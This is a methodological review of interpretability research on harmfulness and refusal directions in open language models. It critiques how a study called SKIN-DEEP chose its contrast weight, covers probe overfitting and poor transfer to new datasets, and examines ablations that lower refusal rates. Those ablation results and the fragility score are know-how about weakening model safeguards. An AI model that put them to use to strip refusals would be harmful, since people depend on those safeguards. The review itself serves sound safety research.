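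The table of held-out results in *SKIN-DEEP* contains neither baseline. Lee and colleagues measure overlap with the mean-difference direction and use it as one of the directions in their interventions, but they do not compare its held-out d with that of cPCA. Their cosines still limit what that comparison could show. In Mistral, the cosine between the leading contrastive component and the mean-difference direction is 0.10, so the gap between the groups along the component is a tenth of the gap along the mean-difference direction. The component could have the higher d only if the spread within the groups were more than ten times as wide along the mean-difference direction as along the component. The corresponding factor is about six for Llama, four for Qwen and three for Gemma.

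Such differences in spread are possible, because a weight of 100 pushes cPCA towards directions with little variance. The calculation is also rough, since the cosines are averaged over layers and the separations are not, but it suggests that the mean-difference direction would be hard to improve on, at least in Mistral. The probe results also suggest that cPCA has no clear advantage, since a supervised classifier and the single contrastive direction are about equally accurate in these models.

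Even if the baselines did better in a held-out comparison, cPCA could still be useful. The mean-difference direction of an aligned model does not show which part of the separation came from alignment, and cPCA with a base-model background is meant to address this. But the case for cPCA would then rest on what it reveals about training, which probe accuracy does not measure.

### When classification is not the goal

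The direction that classifies best may not be the best for other purposes. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 study of Llama-2-7b-chat, compared several ways of finding a direction that represents how pleasant a described situation is. The researchers fitted directions on about half of 13,700 training examples and tested them on about 4,800 others. Logistic regression had the highest accuracy, about 83%. The difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate", which requires no training data, reached about 78%, and even random directions reached about 60%.

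The ranking of the directions changed when the researchers added them to the model's activations to make its text more or less positive. In later layers, the logistic regression direction worked significantly worse than the others. The researchers suggest that it relied on correlations that help classification but do not affect the model's output.

They then removed each direction from the activations and trained a new classifier on what was left. Removing the logistic regression direction made no visible difference to the new classifier, but removing the mean-difference direction took away most of the usable information. The mean difference has a mathematical advantage in this test, because projecting it out leaves the two groups with the same mean. No linear classifier can then do better than a constant guess on the data used to compute the mean difference. The study covers one older model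 and did not include cPCA or Fisher's discriminant, but it shows that choosing by accuracy can favour a direction that is poor for steering or removal.

Xenos and colleagues avoid this problem by tuning their contrast weight r on the outcome they care about, how well a direction steers the model. For each concept, they run three-fold cross-validation over the evaluation prompts and choose the setting that performs best in most folds. They tune the competing methods the same way, including steering with the plain mean difference. Their method beat the mean difference on *AxBench* by 0.36 to 0.47 points on the two-point scale, depending on the model. *SKIN-DEEP* lacks this kind of direct comparison with a supervised baseline. However, their method has an easier task because it starts with a difference of means and uses the contrast only to filter it.

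How much tuning r helped depended on the task. On TruthfulQA, choosing r for each concept instead of fixing it at 1 left the scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B unchanged, at 79.9 and 75.4. For steering Gemma-2-9B towards personality traits, the method scored 76.5 with r fixed at 1 and 80.7 with r tuned. The mean difference scored 77.2, so the method beat it only with r tuned.

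## How the selection can overfit

A contrast weight that scores well on held-out prompts can still do worse on later ones. In a study like *SKIN-DEEP*, this can happen for four reasons:

- The direction may fit peculiarities of the prompts that went into the two covariance matrices.
- The best-scoring weight may have won partly by luck.
- The researcher may also pick the layer and the component that score best, which gives luck many more chances.
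- The held-out prompts may share quirks with the training prompts because both come from the same collections.

Adding prompts from the same collections would reduce the first three problems but not the last, which is probably the most serious for harmful and benign prompts.

### Directions that fit their training prompts

Lee and colleagues tested for the first problem with their split-half check on 50 resamples. Across fourteen models, d averaged 0.070 higher on the fitting half than on the held-out half. In nine of them, the gap was smaller than 0.08 in either direction. With 250 prompts in each group, a single measurement of a d near 3 has a standard error of about 0.13, so the average gap is smaller than the noise in one split.

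This is good evidence that the directions do not depend on a particular set of prompts. A small gap is also expected, because cPCA with a fixed α never uses the labels, unlike the mean-difference direction. cPCA can pick up chance patterns in the variance, but those patterns would separate harmful from benign prompts only by accident.

The check tests the direction but not the choice of α. Lee and colleagues report no result in which they chose α again within each fitting half. If they chose 100 once and reused it, as their description suggests, the held-out halves contain prompts they had already used to choose it. The small gap therefore supports only the claim that, with α fixed at 100, cPCA finds directions that also separate other prompts from the same collections.

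The 95% intervals for the core models come from 50 resamples, so each end depends on the one or two most extreme values. Lee and colleagues call the resamples bootstraps, which usually means drawing prompts with replacement. If they drew 1,000 prompts this way before splitting them, about 39% of the held-out items would have a copy in the fitting half, and the gap would look too small. Splitting the prompts first would avoid this overlap, and their wording, "one half of the prompts", fits that order better.

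The first version of the paper described held-out d as only slightly below peak d, but Llama's held-out d is higher (3.23 against 2.445). The current version reports them separately. The difference between peak d and held-out d does not measure overfitting, because peak d is the highest value over layers and components, not the fitting-half value used to compute the gap of 0.070.

### Luck in the choice of weight

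A held-out accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of prompts. If a probe's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n prompts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The probes for the four core models averaged about 93%. On 200 held-out prompts, the standard error at that accuracy is

√(0.93 × 0.07 / 200) = 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. Suppose all eight weights have a true accuracy of 93%, and the errors in their measured scores are independent. Some will score above 93% by chance and others below, and the researcher will keep the highest. The largest of eight independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would appear about 2.6 points too good. This excess is selection bias. New prompts would bring the accuracy back to about 93%.

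The errors are not independent if the researcher scores every weight on the same prompts, as Lee and colleagues probably did. An unusually easy set of prompts raises all eight scores together without favouring any weight. One weight can outscore another only because of prompts that it classifies correctly and the other does not. If exactly one of any two weights is correct on a share q of the prompts, the relevant standard deviation for comparing their scores is √(q/2n). Two independent classifiers with 93% accuracy would disagree on 13% of prompts, but directions from neighbouring weights may disagree on far fewer.

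The table gives the expected excess of the best score, in percentage points, for equally good options with a true accuracy of 93%.

| Options | Disagree on 13% of prompts (independent) | Disagree on 4% | Disagree on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (weights) | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 256 (weights × 32 layers) | 5.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 2,560 (weights × 32 layers × 10 components) | 6.3 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

These figures use a normal approximation, which overstates the excess for large numbers of independent options because accuracy cannot go above 100%. With 2,560 independent options, an exact binomial calculation gives 5.4 points instead of 6.3.

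The winner's score is most biased when all the weights are equally good. If α = 100 were truly five points better than every other weight, it would nearly always win, and its score would need little correction. This bias is separate from the risk of choosing a worse weight. When all the weights are equally good, choosing any of them loses no accuracy, and the only error is that the reported score is too high. But if one weight has a true accuracy of 93% and another 92%, and they disagree on 4% of the prompts, the worse one will score higher about a quarter of the time.

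Cawley and Talbot (2010) develop the theory of this kind of overfitting in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. Training sets a model's parameters, and a search over settings then fits those settings to the validation score. The search can overfit even if the validation score is unbiased, because random variation in the score can determine which settings are chosen. Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance in a selection criterion matters at least as much as lack of bias. They also found that the errors from this overfitting were often as large as the differences between learning algorithms.

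That finding matters for any comparison between cPCA and the mean-difference direction, because cPCA's score is the best of eight, one for each contrast weight tried, while the mean-difference direction has only one score. If cPCA scored a point or two higher on the prompts used to select its weight, that selection could account for the whole difference.

*Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) shows how large the bias can become. Varma and Simon simulated data in which the two classes did not differ, so every classifier's expected error on new data was 50%. For each data set, they chose the classifier settings with the lowest cross-validated error. That error was below 30% in 38% of the data sets with support vector machines and in 18.5% with shrunken centroids.

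The danger was greater in that simulation than it is in *SKIN-DEEP*. Varma and Simon simulated studies of gene activity, which often have a few dozen samples, and searched for differences where none existed. Lee and colleagues had 1,000 prompts and only eight weights, and their groups clearly differ. Near 93% accuracy, one percentage point corresponds to about 0.15 in d under the midpoint formula, so a bias of 2.6 points would correspond to about 0.4. But only a fifth of the prompts used to compute the d values were also used to choose α, and luck in that fifth would not carry over to the rest. The effect on the published d values is therefore probably below 0.1. Luck in choosing α cannot explain a held-out d near 3, although it could easily explain why 100 beat 50 or 200.

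### Choosing layers and components as well

A search over eight weights is small, but it grows when it also covers layers and components. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and Lee and colleagues examined up to ten components when they looked for a peak separation. They fixed the weight α at 100, so their search covered at most 320 combinations. Trying all eight weights would raise that maximum to 2,560, or to 5,120 for a model with 64 layers.

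With 500 prompts in each group, a d near 3 has a standard error of about 0.09. If 320 combinations were equally good and independent, the highest d would be about 0.27 too high on average. The true excess is probably smaller because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations.

The first-token results in the same paper provide a rough check on this estimate. In a chat format, the first token after the start-of-text marker is usually the same for every prompt, and its activation cannot depend on later tokens, so it should contain almost no information about harmfulness. Yet the peak d at that token was between 0.20 and 0.26 in the five models tested. If there were no true difference between the groups, the largest absolute value among 320 independent values of d would average about 0.20. Selection alone could therefore produce peaks close to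 the published first-token ones, which are small compared with the last-token peaks of 2.78 to 7.35 in the same models.

Lee and colleagues note that peak d is a selected value and that their correction for multiple testing covers the layer-by-layer permutation tests but not these effect sizes. A peak is therefore best read as a description of one set of prompts. Their fragility score partly avoids this problem because it always uses the leading component and sums over layers instead of taking the best layer.

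Some studies choose a layer using data from new sources, so the score on those data is no longer an independent test. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained separate probes for 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and racial hate. They tested the probes at each layer on 100 prompts from HarmBench and 100 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and used the results to pick five layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for later experiments on steering and removing directions. Those experiments are still a fair test, since they use other prompts and other measures. But the HarmBench and GSM8K accuracies at the five chosen layers are probably too high, because each is based on only 100 prompts and can have a standard error of several points.

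### Classes that come from different collections

More held-out prompts would reduce the bias from luck, but they would not help if harmful and benign prompts differ in ways other than harmfulness. In *SKIN-DEEP*, the harmful prompts come from three collections and the benign prompts from two others. A probe that learned to tell these collections apart by their phrasing would score perfectly on held-out prompts, because the training and held-out prompts in every split come from the same five collections.

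In the two-axis example, the group means are 4 apart on the harmfulness axis, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Suppose that 3 of those units come from the style of the collections and only 1 comes from harmfulness. Held-out prompts from the same collections have the same style difference, so d is 4 and the midpoint rule is right 98% of the time. But harmful prompts written in the style of the benign collection have a mean only 1 above the benign mean, which is 1 below the threshold. The rule still classifies 98% of benign prompts correctly, but only 16% of these harmful ones. Even a new threshold halfway between the two means would classify only 69% of prompts correctly.

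A study of an untrained network provides the clearest evidence that such differences exist. Maruyama and Pace studied Olmo 3 7B, a language model whose developers published checkpoints from its training. They used 39 checkpoints, from the random starting weights to the finished chat model. They took harmful prompts from seven categories of BeaverTails and benign prompts from Alpaca, two of the collections in *SKIN-DEEP*. For each category, they computed a mean-difference direction from 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, then tested it on about 150 new prompts of each kind.

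Maruyama and Pace report in an earlier draft that the AUC was already about 0.9 or more near the start of training, which corresponds to a d of at least 1.8 under the normal formula. A network with random weights has learned nothing about harm, but it still turns different words into different vectors, and a linear rule can use those vectors to detect words that are common in one collection and rare in the other.

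To test this explanation, Maruyama and Pace had a language model paraphrase the test prompts. At early checkpoints, the AUC for some categories fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, it stayed near its maximum even before any training, so the paraphrasing had not removed every superficial cue. They then compared harmful prompts with cleaned versions from Wang and colleagues, which keep the sentence structure but remove the harmful content. On this comparison, the untrained network was much closer to chance, with an AUC of 0.5 to 0.7 according to the earlier draft. The AUC then rose during training, as one would expect if the model was learning about harm. When the benign prompts were paraphrases with a different structure, the AUC was again high at early checkpoints. Both vocabulary and sentence structure can therefore separate the groups.

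In the study, the checkpoints after instruction training still had a high AUC on the rewritten prompts, so these models had learned something that survives a change of words. The study therefore does not show that trained models only detect style. But a high score on BeaverTails and Alpaca is weak evidence of such learning, because an untrained network can also get one.

cPCA with a base-model background may be less exposed to this problem than an ordinary probe. Wang and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. When the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, probes scored above 99% in both. If the base model separates the collections by style as strongly as the aligned model does, subtracting its variance penalises the style direction. This is an advantage in principle, but two things could undo it. Instruction training may also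 change how strongly a model represents the form of a request, and that change would survive the subtraction. In addition, the labels that select α coincide exactly with the collections, so the accuracy criterion rewards any weight that lets differences in style through.

### Harmfulness probes on new sources

No one has published a test of Lee and colleagues' cPCA directions on new collections. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested ordinary probes this way, and the results range from a moderate loss of performance to near-total failure.

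Wang and colleagues report the largest drops in accuracy. They trained each probe on one malicious collection together with Alpaca, using the last token's activations at the last layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on BeaverTails and Alpaca scored 99.5% on held-out prompts from those two collections, but it detected only 41.7% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench and 29.0% of those in HarmBench. It correctly classified 86.0% of the prompts in Dolly, a benign collection it had not been trained on. A second probe, trained on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca, detected only 15.2% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench and 7.5% of those in HarmBench, but correctly classified 94.2% of Dolly.

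Wang and colleagues summarise the losses as 15 to 99 percentage points, but in their results the loss on Dolly is sometimes as small as 4 points. The probes mostly err by classifying unfamiliar harmful prompts as benign, as in the two-axis example with the old threshold, so part of the failure may lie in the threshold and not in the direction. An AUC computed on new harmful and benign prompts together would show how much of it is due to the threshold, but the study reports only accuracy on each collection separately.

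Two further results suggest that the probes rely heavily on words. A naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and short phrases and uses no language model, usually scored above 95% on familiar collections. And when given harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, the probes classified 40% to 80% of them as malicious. When Wang and colleagues instead asked three models whether a prompt was safe, the models classified at least 96.5% of each collection correctly. The models can evidently recognise harm across collections, but the probes did not capture the information that makes this possible.

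Training on more data sets appears to help. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 data sets with 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in emails or web pages. After merging two that used the same setup, Fomin trained a probe on all but one data set, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every data set. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 on data sets the probe had not seen. Under the normal formula, d falls from about 3.8 to 1.9, so the separation roughly halves. Across four models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

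The results behind that average varied widely between data sets. The Llama probe still recognised 90.8% of AdvBench's prompts when AdvBench was left out, but only 42.8% of HarmBench's when HarmBench was left out. *SKIN-DEEP* uses both collections, so a high average over the two could hide poor transfer from one to the other. Accuracy on HarmBench also depended on the token position, rising to 65% at the last token before the model's answer.

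Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which data set a prompt came from, and it was right 89.1% of the time using the final layer's activations. After merging, eleven of the data sets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so identifying one of these data sets also identifies the label. Lee and colleagues likewise use only malicious or only benign prompts from each collection. However, the benchmark covers a wider range of attacks than *SKIN-DEEP*, so the size of its loss may not carry over.

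Two smaller results fall between these extremes. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* trained a classifier on the embeddings of Aegis, a moderation data set, and tested it on HarmBench. In Llama-8B, the F1 score fell from 93.1 to 79.1. Shah and colleagues reported that their residual-stream probes averaged 0.89 accuracy on test data and 0.60 on HarmBench and GSM8K. They had only ten harmful prompts for each kind of harm, so the probes may also have had too little training data.

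| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Familiar sources | New sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | BeaverTails, Alpaca | AdvBench | 99.5% accuracy | 41.7% accuracy |
| Shah and colleagues | 55 kinds of harm, Alpaca | HarmBench, GSM8K | 89% accuracy | 60% accuracy |
| *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* | Aegis | HarmBench | F1 of 93.1 | F1 of 79.1 |
| Fomin | All data sets but one | The data set left out | AUC of 0.996 | AUC of 0.912 |

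All four rows are for 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but they use different measures, so the sizes of the losses are not directly comparable. Still, the loss in every row is several times larger than the 2.6 points that luck could produce when choosing among eight weights.

### Remedies and their costs

Nested splits evaluate the whole procedure, including the choice of α. The researcher divides the prompts into five parts and sets one aside. They run a complete cross-validation on the other four to choose α, fit cPCA again on those four with that weight, and test the result on the part they set aside. They repeat this for each part and average the scores. Varma and Simon found that nesting removed most of the bias in their simulations. With eight weights and five inner splits, nesting takes 205 cPCA fits per layer instead of eight. These fits reuse the same activations, so the only extra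 computation is linear algebra. The chosen weight may differ across the five rounds, which makes the result harder to describe but shows how stable the choice is.

**An untouched test set** is simpler. A researcher with 1,000 prompts could fit the directions on 600, choose α on 200, and use the last 200 once, after settling α, the layer and the component. This leaves fewer prompts for fitting and makes the final accuracy estimate noisy. At 93% accuracy, 200 test prompts again give a standard error of 1.8 points, and reducing it to one point would take about 650. The test set also stops protecting against overfitting if the researcher changes something after seeing the result.

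**The one-standard-error rule** comes from work on decision trees. The researcher picks the simplest setting whose score is within one standard error of the best. If α = 100 had the best score, 94% on 200 prompts, every weight that scored above about 92.3% would qualify, and the natural choice would be the smallest, since a smaller weight keeps cPCA closer to ordinary PCA. The rule makes the choice less sensitive to luck, but it may lose a little accuracy, and it doesn't correct the reported score. A small weight also may not be the cautious choice, because it does less to exclude directions that were already strong in the base model.

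**Shuffling the labels** shows how well the selection would score by chance. The researcher assigns the harmful and benign labels at random, runs the whole search again, and records the best score. With 200 held-out prompts and eight independent weights, that score would average about 55% instead of 50%. The test takes little compute for cPCA because the directions don't depend on the labels, so only the small probes need retraining. A real score of 93% would easily exceed the shuffled score, but the test can't show whether the probe relies on harm or on differences in style between the collections, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to both. Running the probe on an untrained copy of the model, as in the Olmo study, is a more useful control for vocabulary.

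**Leaving out whole data sets** is the only one of these remedies that directly tests for quirks of the data sets. Lee and colleagues' prompts would allow a small version with six splits, each leaving out one of the three harmful data sets and one of the two benign ones. Holding out HarmBench and OASST, for example, would leave 300 harmful and 250 benign prompts for fitting the directions and choosing α, and 200 harmful and 250 benign prompts for the test. The estimate would be rough because the six splits overlap and come from only five data sets.

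Fomin reports that each additional logistic probe takes minutes, so computing time is a minor limitation. More importantly, collections made in similar ways can share quirks, and the test then still understates the loss on real traffic. The test also detects the problem but doesn't fix it. Fomin tried seven standard methods for making the probe less dependent on the data set, and the best raised accuracy on unseen data sets by only 0.7 points. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the data set lowered that accuracy by 1.75 points, which suggests that the directions that identify harm partly overlap with those that identify the data set.

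Reporting the full α curve takes almost no extra work, because the researcher has already computed every score. A single high score at α = 100 between two much lower ones would suggest noise, since neighbouring weights should give similar directions. A second curve from collections left out of the fitting would be even more informative. If accuracy on familiar collections kept rising with α while accuracy on new ones fell, the selection would be favouring weights whose directions distinguish the collections.

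## Whether the recovered directions affect refusal

A direction can separate harmful from benign prompts in every collection without affecting whether a model refuses. A probe can use any direction in which activations vary, but the model's later layers respond only to some of them. To find out which directions affect refusal, a researcher has to change the activations along each one and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

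### Prediction and use

Suppose the later layers compute a refusal score u·h from the activation h, and the model refuses when the score passes a threshold. Moving h one unit along a direction v changes the score by u·v. Cohen's d along v depends on δ and W but not on u, so a direction at right angles to u can have a large d and no effect on refusal. A direction close to u does affect the score, but it can have a small d if activations vary widely along it for other reasons.

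A direction can separate harmful from benign prompts even when there is no reason to think the model relies on it. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* included a random direction as a baseline, and in the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 that direction separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUC of 0.74.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested whether a probe that tells true statements from false ones identifies what the model uses to answer. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into many features, only a few of them active at a time. The features closest to the probe's direction were often not the ones that drove the model's answers. Features chosen partly by their activation levels flipped the behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as the features closest to the probe's direction.

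The mismatch can also go in the opposite direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found that a probe could read the count accurately from the objects' final-layer vectors, but these vectors did not influence the output. In the middle layers, the same tokens did influence the output, although a probe could read the count from them only weakly. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy would therefore have selected the final layer, where the vectors had no effect on the output.

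### Recognising harm and refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. The April 2026 study of harmful intent compared four instruction-tuned models with versions that other people had modified to remove refusal. The AUC for detecting harmful prompts differed by at most 0.003 between the two versions of each model, so a probe would score about equally well whether or not the model refuses. The models were small, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, and the study measured only detection.

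In the same study, the harm direction from max-pooled activations and the refusal direction from the last token of the chat format were about 73 degrees apart, yet each separated the prompts with an AUC of at least 0.91 on the other's activations. Projecting the refusal direction out of the data and fitting a new direction changed the AUC by no more than 0.02 on max-pooled activations, but lowered it by 0.19 to 0.40 on last-token activations. The study concludes that probing finds a direction specific to the extraction method, which is not necessarily the feature the model computes with.

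Token position seems to matter because activations at the last token of the instruction mainly reflect harmfulness, while those at the last token of the chat format, which comes after the instruction, mainly reflect refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* examined harmful instructions that three chat models had wrongly accepted. The activations for these instructions resembled those for refused harmful instructions at the first position and those for accepted harmless instructions at the second.

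Lee and colleagues computed their main cPCA directions from raw prompts, which end at the first of these positions. If the pattern holds in their models, those directions are more likely to concern harmfulness than refusal, whatever the contrast weight.

Newer work finds a similar gap between harm and refusal in other models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model in which the separation by harm peaked at layer 9 (d = 0.95). The change in activations that accompanied refusal grew into the late layers, and its cosine with the harm direction never exceeded 0.10.

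Models may also differ in what triggers refusal. In the first of these two studies, refusal depended on harmfulness in two of four models, though the evidence for one of them was only correlational. A third model responded to moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was unclear. A direction that controls refusal in one model may therefore have no counterpart in another.

### The interventions in *SKIN-DEEP*

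Lee and colleagues measured refusal on 100 harmful prompts in six models, before and after removing each of four directions. The table gives the share of prompts that each model refused. An asterisk marks a clear fall, where the 95% interval lies entirely below the interval for the unmodified model.

| Model | Unmodified | Leading ordinary component | Leading cPCA direction | Mean-difference direction | Random direction |
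|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.02* | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.68* | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 0.31 | 0.08* | 0.09* | 0.13* | 0.28 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.06* | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The leading cPCA direction clearly lowered refusal only in Mistral-7B-v0.2, where the other two non-random directions, the mean difference and the leading ordinary PCA component, also clearly lowered it. The mean-difference direction also had a clear effect in Qwen and SOLAR, and the leading ordinary component had one in Llama.

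With cPCA, refusals on SOLAR fell from 22 to 11. A two-proportion test gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is weak evidence when the table contains 18 such comparisons. A paired test on the individual prompts would be more sensitive, but it requires knowing which prompts changed outcome.

Removing the leading cPCA direction did not reduce refusals in any of the four core models, whose cPCA directions had a held-out d of about 3. Qwen provides the clearest evidence because its probe was the most accurate of the four and it refused 86 of 100 prompts, which left ample room for a decrease. Removing the mean-difference direction reduced its refusals by 18, while removing the cPCA direction did not reduce them.

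Lee and colleagues say that removing directions from a shared "low-rank safety subspace" weakens refusal. The table supports the narrower claim that each of the four models whose baseline is not near either extreme has some direction that affects refusal. But in three of them, the clear effect came from an ordinary PCA component or the mean difference, neither of which needs a contrast weight.

A model may use a direction even if removing it has little effect on refusals, because other directions may carry the same information. The refusal score may also be so far above the threshold that reducing it partially does not change the decision, which is plausible for Gemma, with its 96% refusal rate. Mistral-7B-v0.3 had only four refusals to begin with, so its results provide almost no evidence for or against any direction.

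The low baseline refusal rates are another reason for caution. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that Llama-3-8B refused 96% of AdvBench prompts with the full chat format and 59% without the tokens that follow the instruction. Lee and colleagues also used prompts from AdvBench, but their Llama-3.1-8B refused 14%. On 50 other prompts, with a different judge, they found that the same model complied with only 30%. The prompts and the judge evidently affect the measured rate greatly, so an effect found under one set of conditions may not appear under another.

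In an additional check on Llama, removing the fourth ordinary component unexpectedly raised refusal, from 0.14 to 0.32. This is evidence that the interventions did not simply damage the model, and it shows that a direction can strongly suppress refusal.

### Why accuracy can favour the wrong weight

The held-out accuracy used to select α = 100 measures how well a direction predicts. Two weights whose directions predict equally well would score the same, even if only one direction affected refusal. A weight whose direction has less effect on refusal can also score higher.

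Consider a new two-axis example, with one axis for recognising harm and one for refusing. In the aligned model, harmful and benign prompts have means 4 apart on the recognition axis and 3 apart on the refusal axis, with a variance of 1 within each group on both. The base model recognises harm equally well but does not refuse, so its means are 4 apart on the first axis and equal on the second. Suppose that the aligned model's later layers use only the refusal axis. With equal groups,

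C_target = [5, 3; 3, 3.25] and C_background = [5, 0; 0, 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The off-diagonal entries of C_target arise because harmful prompts are high on both axes. The last column of the table is u·v, the effect on the refusal score of moving one unit along the leading direction.

| α | Cohen's d | Accuracy of the midpoint rule | Effect on refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
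| 0 | 5.00 | 99.4% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 99.1% | 0.82 |
| 10 | 3.30 | 95.1% | 1.00 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 93.5% | 1.00 |

As α rises, the subtraction removes the recognition that both models share, and the leading direction turns towards the refusal axis. Its effect on refusal grows, but its accuracy falls because it moves away from the recognition axis, which separates the prompts. Choosing α by accuracy would therefore give α = 0, or α = 1 if the choice is limited to Lee and colleagues' grid, although the higher weights are better for studying refusal.

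This example favours cPCA because it shows how a base-model background could isolate what alignment added. It also gives a reason other than accuracy for using a high weight. But the interventions do not support this for α = 100, because a direction close to the refusal axis should have lowered refusal in Qwen, and the recovered direction did not. In real activations, a high weight may instead select one of the many directions along which the base model varies little, some of which may be unrelated to refusal.

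### Overlap with the mean-difference direction

Lee and colleagues also measured how close the cPCA directions are to the mean-difference direction. In the core models, the cosine between the leading cPCA direction and the mean-difference direction is only 0.10 to 0.33, averaged over layers. But in five of eight models, the mean-difference direction lies within 20 degrees of the subspace spanned by the top five cPCA directions. In the other three, the angles are 29, 41 and 77 degrees.

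Both can hold because the cosine with a subspace combines the cosines with each of its directions. For perpendicular directions with cosines c₁ to c₅, it is

√(c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + c₄² + c₅²)

Mistral-7B-v0.3 is the only model in both sets of results. Its mean-difference direction has a cosine of 0.10 with the leading direction and 0.99 with the subspace. Both values could hold if the mean-difference direction lies almost entirely within the subspace but mostly along directions other than the leading one. A cosine of 0.49 with each of four other directions would be enough to produce the 0.99. The two results also come from different prompt formats and layers, which may contribute to the difference.

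Random directions overlap very little when there are thousands of coordinates. Two random directions in n dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(πn)), which is 0.012 for 4,096 dimensions. For a random direction and a random five-dimensional subspace, the typical cosine is √(5/n), or 0.035. All the measured overlaps are well above these values. Even in Starling, where the angle between the direction and the subspace is 77 degrees, the cosine is 0.23.

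These chance levels are probably too low for activations, whose variance is concentrated in far fewer directions. If both vectors were confined to the same 50 dimensions, the chance levels would be 0.11 for one direction and 0.32 for five. Mistral's 0.10 would then be no better than chance and Starling's 0.23 would be below chance, but a cosine of 0.99 would still be far above it. The subspace result is therefore good evidence that cPCA recovers the mean difference in several models, though not in its leading direction, which is the one the intervention test removed.

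### The fragility score

Lee and colleagues combine their measurements into a Geometric Fragility Score, meant to indicate before any further training how easily a model will lose its refusals, with higher scores meaning more fragile refusal. The score is the sum over layers of w × |d| × (1 − |c|), where w grows in proportion to the layer's depth, d is the separation along the leading cPCA direction, and c is that direction's cosine with the mean-difference direction. Both d and c depend on α because α determines the direction. In Gemma, for example, the cosine averages 0.33 at α = 100, while the leading ordinary component (α = 0) has a cosine of 0.64, so the last factor would fall from 0.67 to 0.36. Lee and colleagues tested the score on seven models that they trained further on small sets of harmless examples. At the largest size, six models complied with every harmful test prompt, while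 Gemma, which had the lowest score, complied with 68% on average. If the score were unrelated to the outcome, the lowest-scoring model would still be the exception one time in seven. Gemma had also complied with every prompt at five smaller sizes, so its advantage appears at only one size. Lee and colleagues call for validation on more models.

### Choosing the weight by its effect

A researcher interested in refusal could choose α by how much the resulting direction changes refusal. Xenos and colleagues similarly tuned their weight on steering results, and Arditi and colleagues selected a refusal direction by its effect on the model's answers rather than by how well it separated prompts.

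Such a selection would need a model whose refusal rate is not close to zero or one, a reliable way of judging answers, and a random direction for comparison. It would also need harmless prompts, because a direction that makes the model incoherent can lower the refusal rate even if it is unrelated to refusal. *Decodability is Not Causality* deals with this by counting interventions only if the output remains coherent.

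Noise would be a larger problem when choosing the weight by refusal rate than by probe accuracy. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusal from 86% to 76% requires about 240 prompts per condition if the test ignores pairing. Testing eight weights would therefore require nearly 2,000 generated answers per model at a single layer, whereas the probe needs none. With only 100 prompts and a refusal rate of 31%, the best of eight equally good weights could look more than six percentage points better than it is. Researchers would have to confirm the chosen weight on a separate set of prompts, and it might differ from model to model.

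The criterion for choosing the contrast weight also has to fit the purpose. A weight chosen for its effect on refusal could be poor for detecting harmful prompts, since models can still recognise harm after losing the ability to refuse. Accuracy on new collections of prompts is the better test for detection.

The search would also pose a security risk, because it would identify the directions that most weaken a model's safeguards. Lee and colleagues withheld their intervention code for this reason. It is safer to measure the model's judgement of whether a request could cause harm, because the model does not have to answer the request. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of such judgements in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. This tests whether the model uses a direction to recognise harm, but not whether the direction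 controls refusal.

A researcher could combine the two criteria by first keeping every weight whose held-out accuracy is within one standard error of the best, then comparing the effects of the corresponding directions on a second set of prompts. This would require fewer interventions, but in the recognition and refusal example the first step would discard the weights of 10 and 100, so the accuracy requirement would have to be looser.
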